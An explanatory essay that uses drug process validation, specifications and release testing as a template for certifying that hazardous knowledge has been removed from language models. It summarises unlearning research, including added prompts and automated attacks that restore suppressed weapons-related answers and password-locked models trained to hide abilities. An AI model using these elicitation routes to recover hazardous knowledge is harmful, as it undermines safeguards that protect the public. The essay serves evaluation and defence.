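# Pharmaceutical process validation and batch release as a template for certifying knowledge removal from language models

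## How medicines are released and what unlearning a language model means

A manufacturer of medicines in the European Union or the United States needs both process validation and batch release before a product reaches patients. Process validation is the collection of evidence, from design through routine production, that a manufacturing process consistently yields acceptable product. Batch release is the decision to allow a particular batch to go on sale, and it is made separately for each batch. Both are part of good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legally required rules for making and checking medicines consistently.

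Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have a problem that looks partly similar. Before releasing a model, some try to remove hazardous knowledge, meaning information or skills that could help someone cause serious harm, such as by making a biological weapon. Anyone certifying that the knowledge was gone would need evidence, and drug manufacturing offers a well-developed example of how to gather it. The comparison is an analogy, and no regulator certifies language models in this way.

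### One batch of tablets, from approval to pharmacy

A batch, for example of 500 mg paracetamol tablets, is a defined quantity of product that comes from one process run and that the manufacturer expects to be uniform. Before the run, the company has obtained a marketing authorisation, which is the regulator's approval of the medicine. The authorisation fixes how and where the company makes the tablets and from which starting materials. It also contains the specification, which lists the tablets' required attributes, each with a test method and an acceptance limit. The specification might require an average of between 475 and 525 mg of paracetamol per tablet, measured by a stated method of chemical analysis. It would also cover impurities and the time a tablet takes to dissolve.

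The company must also have validated its process. *Process Validation* (2011), the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) guidance to industry, covers this work from process design, through qualification for commercial manufacture, to continued checks in routine production. Validation includes finding the critical process parameters, which are the settings whose variation affects an important attribute of the medicine. The force of the tablet press is probably one, since a tablet pressed too hard may dissolve too slowly.

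Staff then run the process, keeping a batch record of the lots of starting material, the settings operators used and the results of checks during the run. Any departure from the approved process or test method is a deviation, and someone has to investigate it. Laboratory staff sample the finished batch and carry out release tests, whose results are used to decide whether to release it. US regulations, as FDA summarises them, require samples that represent the batch, a sampling plan that gives statistical confidence, and results that meet specifications fixed beforehand.

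The finished tablets cannot go on sale yet. *Annex 16* (European Commission, 2015), the part of the EU's GMP guide that covers release, divides the last phase into checking, certification and transfer to saleable stock. Until certification, the batch stays at the factory or travels under quarantine to another approved site, and separate storage, labels or computer controls stop anyone from shipping it early. A named expert, the Qualified Person (QP), must certify each batch before it is released in the European Union. The certificate identifies the product, its strength, the batch number and the destination countries, and includes a signed and dated statement that every manufacturing stage complied with GMP and the marketing authorisation. The tablets can then go to wholesalers and pharmacies.

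### Why regulators want both kinds of evidence

In the 1970s manufacturers had a series of contamination problems with large bottles of fluid for injection, and the idea took hold that testing the finished product could not assure its quality, according to GaBI Online's *Quality by design in biomanufacturing* (2012). FDA now treats it as a basic principle that quality "cannot be adequately assured merely by in-process and finished-product inspection or testing". The agency expects the manufacturer to design quality into the product and to control each step of the process.

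Many release tests destroy the tablet, so the laboratory can test only a small share of the batch. Suppose that one tablet in a thousand is contaminated and the laboratory tests 100. The chance that all 100 are clean is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90 per cent, so the contaminated batch will usually pass. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one contaminated tablet, the laboratory would have to destroy about 3,000. Even a larger sample would not reveal problems that the test's designers didn't think to look for.

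Under the US statute that FDA cites, a drug counts as adulterated if the methods used to make it do not conform to GMP, so a tablet with the right contents can still be illegal to sell.

Process evidence goes out of date. A company validates a process at one time and then runs it for years while suppliers, machines and staff change. FDA requires manufacturers to keep the process under control despite these changes. Tests on each batch can catch problems that nobody noticed during production. The European Commission requires a full analysis of each batch from a country that has no mutual recognition agreement or similar arrangement with the EU. This analysis must take place inside a member state before certification, even if the batch's paperwork is good.

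### Weights, training and unlearning

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. It calculates each prediction by combining a numerical form of the input with its weights, also called parameters, which are typically billions of numbers. During training, a computer works through an enormous collection of text, compares each prediction with what actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers usually then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset, for example to make it follow instructions or decline certain requests.

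What a model can produce about a virus, for example, depends on many weights that also serve other purposes, so an engineer cannot simply find that knowledge and delete it. Developers instead have two broad options. Data filtering means leaving chosen material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Unlearning means changing a model after training so that it no longer holds the chosen knowledge. In the rest of this comparison, "removal pipeline" means the whole documented procedure, including both filtering and unlearning.

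The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formal account of unlearning. A training algorithm A turns a dataset D into weights θ = A(D). D consists of a forget set, the material to remove, and a retain set, everything else. The ideal outcome is the model that training would have produced from the retain set alone. Training involves random choices, so the same data can give somewhat different weights on different runs. Exact unlearning therefore requires the unlearned weights to follow the same probability distribution as weights retrained from scratch on the retain set. Agreement between the two models on a finite list of prompts is not enough to meet this definition.

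Retraining a large model costs a great deal, so most methods adjust the weights they already have. They search for new weights that give a low value of a combined score:

score = λ₁ × (removal loss) + λ₂ × (error on retained material) + γ × (distance from the original weights)

The multipliers λ₁, λ₂ and γ set how much each term counts, and some methods drop the last term. In the simplest version, gradient ascent, the removal loss is the ordinary prediction error on the forget set with its sign reversed. Lowering the score then makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text, while the second term preserves its other abilities.

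Hazardous knowledge does not fit this scheme well. As Xu and colleagues point out, a fact or capability may come from training records that nobody has identified, and a convenient forget set can omit records that contributed to it. A model's knowledge of how to grow a dangerous organism might come from weapons literature, but it might equally come from thousands of ordinary microbiology papers that the developer has good reason to keep.

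A model that no longer gives a dangerous answer may still hold the knowledge in its weights without showing it in ordinary use, which is called suppression. Fine-tuning a model to refuse can produce suppression, and so can an unlearning method that changes the weights without removing the knowledge. Further training may then bring the answers back. Xu and colleagues therefore hold that neither a refusal nor a change in the weights establishes removal. How much the difference between suppression and removal matters depends partly on who has the weights. A developer that keeps them on its own servers can watch for misuse and control who fine-tunes the model, but once the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can continue training. Even if the knowledge is removed from the weights, a product that can search the web may still retrieve it.

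### The comparison and where it strains

Four parts of the pharmaceutical system have rough counterparts in the release of a language model.

| Medicines | Language model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | Removal pipeline | No marketing authorisation fixes the pipeline |
| Batch | One trained model | A batch contains many units; copies of a model are identical |
| Release test | Evaluation before release | The evaluation measures a stand-in for the hazard |
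| Qualified Person | Certifier, a named person who would sign for the removal | No law creates or defines the role |

The missing authorisation and the missing legal role are gaps that a legislature could fill. Two other differences lie in the subject matter.

There is no direct assay for hazardous knowledge in a language model. A chemist can dissolve a tablet and measure the paracetamol in it. The attribute that matters in a model is whether it could help a person do serious harm that they could not otherwise have done, and nobody can run that experiment to the end. Evaluators instead use proxy tests, such as the model's score on exam questions about virology. A model would be expected to score low whether the knowledge had been removed or only suppressed. Some researchers examine the weights instead. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) cites work by Hong and colleagues,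 who found patterns in the parameters that correlate strongly with particular dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses) and judged unlearning by whether those patterns changed. This is closer to an assay than an exam is, but it detects a correlate of the knowledge, and inferring the hazard from that correlate still takes judgement.

The comparison is also strained because each process run makes one model. This helps the certifier with testing. Every copy of the weights is the same and testing does not use them up, so a result from one copy holds for all of them and the sampling problem with the tablets disappears. But it makes process validation harder, because that relies on evidence that the same process repeatedly gives acceptable product. A developer may train a large model once, then change the data, size and method for the next, so the certifier would be asked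 to trust a process that had been run only once.

### Earlier proposals to regulate AI like medicines

Calls to regulate AI like medicines were already common in 2023, when both industry leaders and regulators wanted stronger scrutiny before sale (AI Now Institute, *Lessons from the FDA for AI*, 2024). The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts, likens foundation models (general-purpose models such as GPT-4) to Class III medical devices, the FDA's highest-risk category. It proposes approval gates, which a developer may pass only after satisfying a regulator, including one just before wide release. It also borrows third-party evidence and endpoints, the outcomes that regulator and developer agree on before a clinical trial. These tools come from product approval. The report's closest equivalent to manufacturing control is a quality management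 system, a standing set of documented procedures, which it would apply mainly to documenting training data and models. AI Now Institute (2024) is more doubtful about applying the FDA's approach to AI. In its view, the approach suits finished applications, whose safety and effectiveness can be checked for a definite use, but faces potentially intractable problems with foundation models.

That objection is weaker against a certificate of knowledge removal than against a general approval. The certificate would claim only that a model lacks certain knowledge, not that it is safe or useful in other respects. Manufacturing control also uses narrow claims, because the person who certifies a batch compares it with a specification that a regulator has already accepted. Whoever wrote the specification for a model would then face much of the difficulty that AI Now describes.

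No published work appears to apply GMP itself to unlearning, though this is hard to confirm in a field that publishes so quickly. Most writing on GMP and AI instead concerns the AI tools that drug companies use. *VITAL* (2026), for example, is a framework for validating AI agents in drug development and clinical trials. Work on checking unlearning tends to borrow from auditing. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), for instance, models a contest between an operator who decides how thoroughly to unlearn and an auditor who decides how hard to inspect, with fines for non-compliance.

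*From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest parallel to batch release. It covers the deletion of particular training records, for example after a user withdraws consent. The operator fixes a contract before release, and a verifier separate from the unlearning program checks the actual file to be released. If the verifier cannot certify the file, the operator withholds or repairs it, and a repaired file needs a new certificate. One form of the contract requires the file's weights to lie within a set distance of the weights that retraining on the remaining data would give. The verifier can prove an upper limit on that distance without retraining, because the part of the model that changes is mathematically simple enough for retraining to have a unique solution. In the main case, that part is a final layer fitted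 by ridge regression (a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients).

Zhao and colleagues also tried a less demanding check, which tested only whether the file solved the equations stored by the service. Rounding errors had made the stored equations differ from the true ones, so this check passed files that broke the contract. Verification against the retraining reference eliminated these false releases. It requires such a reference, which the operator has for a deletion request because the request specifies which records to remove. A developer who wants to remove a model's ability to help with a biological weapon has no such list of records, and so has no agreed reference model for comparison.

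## Writing the specification a certificate would rest on

A developer who has no list of records to remove needs some other written standard for a clean model. Drug companies write a standard for every product and must justify each number in it.

### How a drug specification is built

Under FDA's *Q6A Specifications* (2000), the company proposes the tests, methods and limits in a specification, and the regulator approves them as conditions of the marketing authorisation. Regulators and industry bodies agreed on this guideline through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH).

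For a new chemical drug, the specification normally covers appearance, identity, the amount of active ingredient, and impurities. The choice of test method can matter as much as the limit. For example, chromatography separates a mixture and records how long each component takes to pass through a column, but two related compounds may take the same time. FDA therefore does not accept a single time as proof of identity, though it generally accepts results from two chromatographic methods that work on different principles.

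To justify a limit, the company draws on development data, stability studies, and measurements of the batches it used in toxicology studies and clinical trials. Those batches link laboratory measurements to effects in animals and patients. FDA's *Q3A Impurities in New Drug Substances* (2008) treats an impurity level as qualified, meaning that data support its biological safety, if safety or clinical studies have adequately tested it. If the trial batches contained 0.2 per cent of a by-product and the studies found nothing wrong, the company could propose 0.2 per cent as the limit, and its application would show which batch went into which study. The limit can be no higher than the safety data justify, and the process should be able to achieve it and the laboratory to measure it.

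### One impurity limit, worked through

Some impurities damage DNA and may cause cancer even at very low levels. A clinical trial with a few thousand patients could not reveal one extra cancer per 100,000 people, so companies derive these limits mainly from animal data. The ICH guideline for this is M7, published in the United States as FDA's *M7(R2) Assessment and Control of DNA Reactive (Mutagenic) Impurities in Pharmaceuticals* (2023). Its default acceptable intake for long-term treatment is 1.5 micrograms a day. For a drug with a daily dose of 300 mg, the limit follows by division:

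limit = acceptable intake ÷ daily dose = 0.0015 mg ÷ 300 mg = 0.000005, or 5 parts per million

The 1.5 micrograms corresponds to a theoretical excess risk of 1 cancer in 100,000 people over a lifetime of daily exposure. For comparison, more than 1 person in 3 develops some form of cancer.

Toxicologists extrapolated the default from the dose at which half the animals in a study develop tumours, using the most sensitive species and tumour site and assuming that risk falls in proportion to dose. For ethylene oxide, which has animal data of its own, that dose is 21.3 mg per kilogram of body weight a day in rats. Reducing the risk from 1 in 2 to 1 in 100,000 means dividing the dose by 50,000, which gives about 0.4 micrograms per kilogram a day, or 21.3 micrograms a day for a person who weighs 50 kg. The limit for ethylene oxide in the 300 mg drug would then be 71 parts per million.

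The method also assumes that risk depends on the total amount a person takes in, so a shorter treatment can have a higher daily limit. For a drug that patients take for less than a month, the acceptable intake of an untested mutagenic impurity rises to 120 micrograms a day, or 400 parts per million of a 300 mg dose.

FDA calls this use of a numerical cancer risk "a highly hypothetical concept" and expects the real increase in cancer to be much smaller. But a critic can see where the 5 parts per million came from and dispute the rat data, the straight-line extrapolation or the accepted risk separately.

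### Four claims a removal certificate could make

A certificate of knowledge removal could make at least four different claims. The table shows each as a line in a specification, with illustrative limits.

| Claim | Method | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The model is statistically indistinguishable from one never trained on the data | Mathematical proof about the unlearning algorithm | ε no more than 0.1, δ no more than 0.000001 |
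| (b) The model scores near chance on a proxy test | 1,000 exam questions with four options each | 22 to 28 per cent correct |
| (c) Recovering the knowledge is expensive | Attempts to restore it by further training | At least $100,000 |
| (d) The model gives a person no meaningful help towards harm | Trial with and without the model | Success rises by less than 1 percentage point |

### Indistinguishable from a model never trained on the data

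Certified unlearning relaxes exact unlearning by allowing a small, stated gap between the unlearned model and a retrained one. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) gives the formal definition, which borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting what a computation reveals about its input data.

Let X be the model that the unlearning algorithm produces, and let Y be the model that a reference algorithm produces from the retain set alone. Both depend partly on chance. The unlearning is (ε, δ)-certified if some reference algorithm exists for which, whatever the forget set and for every set S of possible models,

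Pr[X ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[Y ∈ S] + δ

Pr[Y ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[X ∈ S] + δ

S might be the set of models that correctly answer a certain question about a toxin. The first line then means that unlearning can produce such a model at most e^ε times as often as the reference algorithm does, plus a small allowance δ. The second line sets the same limit with the two algorithms swapped. With ε at 0.1, the multiplier is about 1.11, so if 10 per cent of reference models answer correctly, at most about 11 per cent of unlearned models will. With ε at 10, the multiplier is about 22,000. An answer that only 1 reference model in 100,000 would give could come from 22 per cent of unlearned models, so the certificate would guarantee very little.

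With a small ε, this would be the strongest evidence of removal that the four claims offer. The guarantee covers every test of the unlearned model, including tests nobody has invented yet, and it also covers further training. If an algorithm only suppressed the knowledge, a little fine-tuning would restore it in the unlearned model but not in the reference model, and that difference would violate the bound.

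Nobody can yet check the claim in practice for a large language model. Most certified algorithms need a convex loss, meaning that the error, plotted against the weights, forms a single bowl. A neural network's error has a far more complicated shape, and Sarmasarkar and colleagues count only a handful of recent methods with guarantees for such cases. Their audit of unlearning algorithms used CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled pictures, and text by Shakespeare. The guarantee also describes the algorithm over many possible runs, so inspecting one finished model file could not confirm it.

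Even a perfect proof would establish only that the model is almost the same as a reference model trained without the records in the forget set. It would not establish that the hazard is gone. If the forget set omitted some hazardous records, the reference model would have learned from them too, and both models could be equally dangerous.

### Exam scores and recovery costs

A score near chance is the easiest claim to check, because an exam takes little compute to run on a model of any size. Guessing among four options gives 25 per cent on average. On 1,000 questions, a pure guesser would score between about 22 and 28 per cent in 95 exams out of 100, which is the basis for the range in the table. The range needs a lower limit as well as an upper one because a model that scored 15 per cent would be avoiding the right answers more often than chance would explain, which suggests that it can still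 recognise them.

A pass would establish that the model did not show the knowledge under the exam's conditions. It would not establish whether the knowledge had been removed or suppressed, and it would not cover practical skills that multiple-choice questions cannot test.

Drug specifications use stand-ins too. Some drugs can exist in several crystal forms, and a change of form inside a finished tablet is very hard to measure, so FDA generally accepts a surrogate such as how fast the tablet dissolves. For some products, it also allows companies to replace the dissolution test with a simpler test of how fast the tablet breaks up, preferably where the company has established how the two are related. An exam about viruses would need a similar study connecting scores with the ability to cause harm, even if the exam reliably detected textbook knowledge.

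Requiring a minimum amount of effort to recover the knowledge would give better evidence that it was removed and not just suppressed. The certifier would hire a team to train the model further, and would record the computing time, data and expertise the team needed before the model could pass the exam again. This is feasible on a large model if the developer provides the weights and someone pays for the work. A single success using less than the minimum would refute the claim, but a failure would show only that this team did not succeed with its methods and budget. A better method might need far fewer resources.

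Removal can't make knowledge cost more to recover than it would cost to teach to a model that never had it. If someone with the right textbooks can teach it to such a model for $50,000, no removal method can meet a specification that requires recovery to cost at least $100,000. A fairer specification might require recovery to cost about as much as teaching a model that had never learned the material, but the certifier would need such a model for comparison.

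Recovering the removed knowledge is likely to become cheaper as computers and training methods improve. Medicines deteriorate over time too, and the European Union requires separate specifications for release and for shelf life where the two differ, so a company can apply a stricter limit at release. If the cost of recovery halved every year, a model that had to meet the $100,000 limit after three years would need a recovery cost of at least $800,000 at release. The claim would still not cover who might pay that sum or what they could do with the knowledge.

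### No meaningful help towards harm

The claim the public would presumably care about is that a model gives no meaningful help. This means that a person with the model would do no meaningfully better than a similar person with only search engines, books and other available models. The certifier could randomly assign volunteers to the two groups, give everyone a harmless task that resembles part of a dangerous one, and compare how many succeed.

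Such a trial can be run on a model of any size, but it needs many participants when successes are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of people succeed without the model, and the certifier wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 2 per cent. By the usual statistical standards, the trial would need about 2,300 people in each group. A smaller trial could easily find no difference even if the model had doubled the success rate.

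A good result would establish that people like the volunteers gained little on that task in the time they had. It would not cover people with more training or patience, or account for the differences between the harmless task and the real one. It also would not show that any knowledge had been removed from the model. An untreated model containing many textbook facts might give no measurable help to people who already own the textbooks, and even without those facts a model might still help considerably by planning the work and diagnosing failed experiments.

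### Justifying a limit without a dose-response curve

For a large model, a certifier could currently base a specification on exam scores and how hard the removed knowledge is to recover, perhaps with a small trial as well. Xu and colleagues describe a pass rule of roughly this form. The removed material's remaining influence must stay below a maximum, the abilities the developer wants to keep must stay above a minimum, and unrelated changes must stay within a limit. These conditions must hold for every route by which the material could reappear, every type of access or attack tested, and every time the evaluators check. The evaluators declare the thresholds before judging success, and if a test is missing, the claim is unsupported.

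The rule cannot supply the numbers. Under M7, toxicologists can relate an amount of impurity to a probability of cancer using a dose-response curve, or at least one measured point and an assumed line. No known curve links the knowledge left in a model to the probability of harm. To justify a limit of 28 per cent on the exam rather than 35 per cent, a developer would have to estimate how much more harm the extra seven points make possible, and there are no data for that estimate.

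The assumption that risk is proportional to exposure would also be hard to carry over. Halving the intake of a carcinogen halves the calculated risk, but making a weapon takes many steps, and a person who doesn't know how to do one of them may fail. Removing a single fact might therefore prevent almost all the harm, or none if the fact is easy to find elsewhere. Even removing 99 per cent of the relevant facts might barely reduce the risk if the model keeps a critical one.

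M7 is hypothetical too, since nobody has observed the 1 in 100,000 risk, and that is some reason not to hold a certificate for a model to a higher standard. But the toxicologists use the most sensitive species and tumour site, so their limit is probably stricter than it needs to be. A developer who picked 28 per cent would not know whether the limit was too strict or too lax.

A developer could instead base the limit on what the best available removal pipeline achieves. Drug companies do this for some impurities, but FDA recommends it where there is no safety concern, and weapons knowledge is a safety concern. M7 has a closer precedent. If a company has reduced a mutagenic impurity as far as is reasonably practicable and still cannot get it below the acceptable limit, FDA may accept a higher limit after weighing the drug's benefits against its risks. Certifying removal on that basis would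 be more honest than calling the remaining knowledge safe, but it would still require some estimate of the risk.

Harmful conclusions can also follow from permitted knowledge. A chemist can often purify a drug because the impurity is a different substance, but the facts behind a dangerous procedure may each be harmless, and a model that reasons well might work out a missing step from them. A limit on what the model remembers about listed topics would then understate what it can tell a user, and the gap would probably grow as models get better at reasoning.

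### Nitrosamines in blood-pressure tablets

In June 2018 a manufacturer of valsartan, a blood-pressure medicine in the sartan class, reported that its product contained NDMA. NDMA is a nitrosamine, a type of compound that regulators class as probably carcinogenic in humans on the basis of animal studies. The European Medicines Agency's (EMA) *Nitrosamine impurities in human medicines* (2025) traces the NDMA to the manufacturing process. Manufacturers used sodium nitrite to destroy a leftover reagent, and the nitrite could react with dimethylamine, a breakdown product of the solvent, to form NDMA.

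Such compounds were known to be dangerous. M7 lists N-nitroso compounds, the wider chemical group that includes nitrosamines, among those so potent that even the default intake of 1.5 micrograms a day may be too high. But nobody had recognised them as potential impurities in sartans, according to EMA's *European regulators make recommendations drawing on lessons learnt from presence of nitrosamines*. A company's discussion of impurities need only cover those it might reasonably expect from the chemistry. Specifications do include a general limit for unlisted impurities, but a very potent one can cause harm below that limit. FDA wants special test methods for such impurities, and a company can develop those methods only if it expects the impurities.

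Contaminated batches had apparently passed their release tests for years. In the worst case in EMA's *EU Review of Sartans with Nitrosamine impurities*, exposure to two nitrosamines at their highest levels between 2011 and 2018 carries a theoretical excess risk of 29.5 cancers per 100,000 people. That is about 30 times the acceptable risk under M7, though still small compared with the ordinary lifetime risk of cancer.

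Regulators later set a default limit of 18 nanograms a day for nitrosamines that had no data of their own, which is 0.06 parts per million of a 300 mg dose. They also told companies to review all their human medicines, and had to extend the deadlines because sufficiently sensitive test methods were difficult to develop. A specification for a language model would have the same weakness, since it could cover only the kinds of hazardous knowledge that someone had thought to list. Regulators could add nitrosamines to the specifications and have companies change their processes, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall every copy when someone identifies a new hazard.

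Ranitidine, a medicine for stomach acid, was a harder case. Regulators suspected that the drug itself degraded into NDMA during storage, and that more could form after a patient swallowed it. Purifying the ingredient more carefully would not solve that problem. In 2020 the EU suspended the marketing authorisations of all ranitidine medicines, according to the EMA. A model that can work out dangerous steps from permitted knowledge resembles ranitidine more than valsartan.

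## Testing for hazardous knowledge without a direct assay

A drug company has to show that each test method in its specification works before it can use the results. A certifier of language models would need similar evidence for each proxy test, but that evidence would be harder to get because nobody can compare the test scores with a direct measurement of the hazard.

### What a drug test must show before its result counts

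The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Q2(R2) Guideline on validation of analytical procedures* (2023) covers the tests that companies use to release batches and check their stability in storage. Before validating a test, the company writes a protocol that states the test's purpose and the criteria it must meet.

Specificity means the test responds to the substance in question without interference from other substances. Accuracy is how close the results are to an accepted true value. Precision is how close repeated results are to one another, whether the same analyst repeats the test right away, a colleague repeats it on another day, or another laboratory does so. The detection limit is the lowest amount the test can detect, even if it cannot measure that amount exactly.

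Chemists can check these properties because they can prepare samples whose contents they know. To check accuracy, for instance, they add a known amount of an impurity to clean product and compare the test result with that amount. If they cannot prepare the impurity, they can compare the results with those of a second method, ideally one that works on a different principle.

The evidence needed to validate a test depends on the claim it supports. A test that measures how much of an impurity is present normally needs evidence of specificity, accuracy and precision. A test that only shows whether the impurity is below a limit normally needs just specificity and a detection limit. A claim that no more than a trace of knowledge remains in a model is a limit claim, so the certifier would not have to measure the trace. A claim that recovering the knowledge would cost at least $100,000 depends on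 measuring that cost, so the test would also need evidence of accuracy and precision.

### Positive controls in the sterility test

In a sterility test, technicians put samples of the product into a nutrient medium, keep it warm for at least 14 days and look for growth. The product passes if none appears. The samples may have contained no living microbes, or the medium may have been unable to support them.

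*Sterility Tests*, a chapter of the United States Pharmacopeia (the official US collection of drug standards), therefore requires a growth promotion test on each batch of medium. Technicians add no more than 100 colony-forming units (roughly 100 living cells) of a microbe and wait up to three days for bacteria or five for fungi. They test six species separately, three in each of the two usual media. The medium is suitable only if growth is clearly visible. The medium with added microbes is a positive control, a sample known to contain what the test should detect. Technicians also incubate some medium with nothing added as a negative control, and it must stay free of growth for 14 days.

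Even a good medium can give a false pass if the product itself stops microbes from growing, as an antibiotic would. In the method suitability test, technicians add the same small number of microbes to two vessels of medium, one with the product and one without, and compare the growth. If the product slows or prevents growth, they have to neutralise its effect, for example with an enzyme that breaks down penicillin, and repeat the test. The laboratory repeats this check for every new product and whenever the test conditions change.

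An unlearning method can lower a model's exam score without removing the knowledge, just as an antibiotic can prevent visible growth in the medium without removing the contaminant. Researchers usually give the exam to the untreated model first. A high score shows that the exam can detect knowledge the model displays freely, which corresponds to growth promotion. The equivalent of method suitability would be to give the exam to a model known to hold the knowledge in suppressed form, and to repeat this for each new model and unlearning method.

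### Multiple-choice exams

Much of the research on removing hazardous knowledge has relied on WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions that Li and colleagues published in 2024. It measures how often a model correctly answers direct questions about topics such as hazardous biology. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) gave the biology questions to Llama-3-8B, a small model with public weights. The untreated model got 69 per cent right, so the test does detect knowledge that a model displays.

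The ICH guideline has a formula that can give such an exam a detection limit:

detection limit = 3.3 × σ ÷ S

Here σ is the standard deviation of the result when none of the substance is present, and S is how much the result rises for each added unit of the substance. On an exam of 1,000 questions with four options each, the score of a model that guesses every answer has a standard deviation of 1.37 percentage points. Knowing another 1 per cent of the answers raises the score by 0.75 points, since the model would have guessed a quarter of them correctly anyway. The detection limit is 3.3 × 1.37 ÷ 0.75, or about 6 per cent of the answers.

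That figure assumes that the model's answers reflect all the knowledge in its weights. Suppose an unlearning method leaves every answer in the weights, but the model gives only 1 in 50 of them and guesses on the other questions. S falls to 0.015, and the calculated detection limit rises to about 300 per cent of the answers, which is above the possible maximum of 100 per cent. The model would score 26.5 per cent on average and would usually pass a test with a limit of 28 per cent.

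Something like this happened in experiments by Diamant and colleagues. They applied five unlearning methods to two models, then repeated the exam questions with added text designed to draw out the answers. On Llama-3-8B, RMU, which scrambles the model's internal response to hazardous topics, lowered the score on the plain exam to 25 per cent, and another method, SimNPO, lowered it to 26 per cent. With the most effective of the added prompts, the RMU model scored 28 per cent and the SimNPO model 60 per cent.

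A low score on hazardous questions can also come from general damage to the model. After the researchers used RMU to remove cybersecurity knowledge from Llama-3-8B, the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell from 60 to 23 per cent, which is about what guessing would give. A certifier who looked only at the hazardous questions would have passed the model despite this damage.

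To check for damage closer to the removed subject, Diamant and colleagues wrote safe questions about neighbouring topics, 100 in biology and 100 in cybersecurity. When RMU removed hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B, the model lost only about 1 point on MMLU, but its score on the neighbouring biology questions fell from 98 to 47 per cent. The questions are an imperfect check on specificity, because a language model wrote them and no human expert reviewed the biology set. Untreated Llama-3-8B also answered all 100 biology questions correctly but only 69 per cent of the hazardous ones, which suggests that the safe questions were easier.

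### Open-ended questions and persistent questioners

An evaluator can question a model as a chatbot user would, asking in their own words, adding context and following up, and then have experts grade the answers. This measures what that evaluator managed to draw out, and it can cover explanations and troubleshooting that a multiple-choice exam leaves out. The results are less precise because a model's answers vary between runs and graders disagree. Following the ICH guideline, a laboratory would have other graders mark fresh answers on another day, preferably without knowing which model wrote them.

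An evaluator may miss hazardous knowledge because they didn't find the right wording to elicit it. Testing is also harder to trust when an unlearning method leaves the weights unchanged and alters the input, internal activity or output while the model is in use. According to *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, such methods may suppress the visible answer but leave the underlying representation intact. Questioning the model would then test only the filter, which someone with the weights could remove.

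The evaluator's access to the model also affects the result. Diamant and colleagues tested several models, including a Llama-3-8B treated with an unlearning method called OrthoGrad. It scored 27 per cent when asked directly and 25 per cent under each of two attacks that used only conversation. An automated search for effective prompts, which needs the weights, raised the score to 62 per cent. But for Zephyr-7B treated with ELM, another unlearning method, a gradual conversation raised the score to 54 per cent and the automated search only to 49. An evaluator would have to try several attacks and could still miss the most effective one.

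Persistent questioning can also produce false failures. Diamant and colleagues dropped one attack, in which a language model writes and refines the prompts, because the prompts leaked clues. One prompt mentioned that a substance was not a component of a vaccine just before a question asking which substance was not a component, so a model could answer correctly by reading the prompt. Giving the same prompts to a model that never learned the material would be a suitable negative control.

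As a positive control, evaluators could use a password-locked model, which researchers have trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. The evaluators would not know the password. If they could not draw out the hidden ability, their failure to draw out hazardous knowledge from the candidate model would be only weak evidence that the knowledge was gone.

### Probes of internal activations

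A probe is a simple classifier trained to read information from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, so it doesn't rely on the model's answers. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, used probes to test whether an unlearned model still processes the removed texts differently from others.

The researchers' main experiments used profiles of 200 invented authors, some of which the models had to forget. They trained one probe on the original model's activations and another on the unlearned model's to predict whether a text came from the forget set. They defined residual knowledge as the information about the right prediction that the two models still shared. They measured it in bits, with a maximum of one because the prediction was yes-or-no.

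On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, residual knowledge ranged from 0.41 bits after gradient ascent to 0.08 bits after RMU. A model retrained without the forget set had 0.002 bits, so the probe passed its negative control. Ranking the unlearning methods by residual knowledge sometimes gave a different order from ranking them by the models' outputs. On an output scale where a retrained model scores 1, NPO scored 0.73 on Google's Gemma and RMU scored 0.56, so NPO seemed to forget better. But NPO left 0.23 bits of residual knowledge, compared with 0.07 for RMU.

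The researchers also compared residual knowledge with the success of attacks that try to reverse unlearning. The correlation was 0.60 to 0.71 for fine-tuning attacks and 0.45 to 0.56 for a method that alters the model's activity during use. A common test of whether a text was in the training data did worse in every comparison. The probe therefore seems to measure something relevant to recovery, but it could not replace a recovery test.

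Goel and colleagues suggest that a value close to zero could certify unlearning. But their estimate is a lower limit on the information present, and a release test needs an upper limit on how much could remain. A high value is good grounds for rejecting a model, but a low value may mean only that this kind of probe could not read the information. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point to such a case, in which probes of models treated with RMU did poorly although people could still get the knowledge out with the right prompts.

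The probe also detects whether a text belonged to the forget set, not whether the model could help someone cause harm. It would flag both hazardous and harmless texts as remembered. For a positive control, a certifier could train a model on harmless invented records, suppress them without removing them from the weights, and check whether the probe finds them.

### Recovery tests

If an unlearned model recovers knowledge after further training, that training may have taught the knowledge afresh. Deeb and Roger, early critics of judging unlearning by a model's answers, designed a test in 2024 to address this problem. They divided a set of unrelated facts into five parts, retrained the unlearned model on four and tested it on the fifth. Learning the date of one event should not reveal the date of another, so correct answers on the fifth part would have to come from knowledge that remained in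 the weights after unlearning. They tested three unlearning methods on knowledge that Llama 3 had acquired in its original training. The retrained models reached at least 88 per cent of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining.

The study also includes both a positive and a negative control. For the positive control, the researchers trained only the first half of a model's layers on the birth years of invented people. They then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the facts had to still be there. Accuracy on those facts fell to 35 per cent, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83 per cent. For the negative control, they gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen the birth years, and its accuracy reached no more than 31 per cent.

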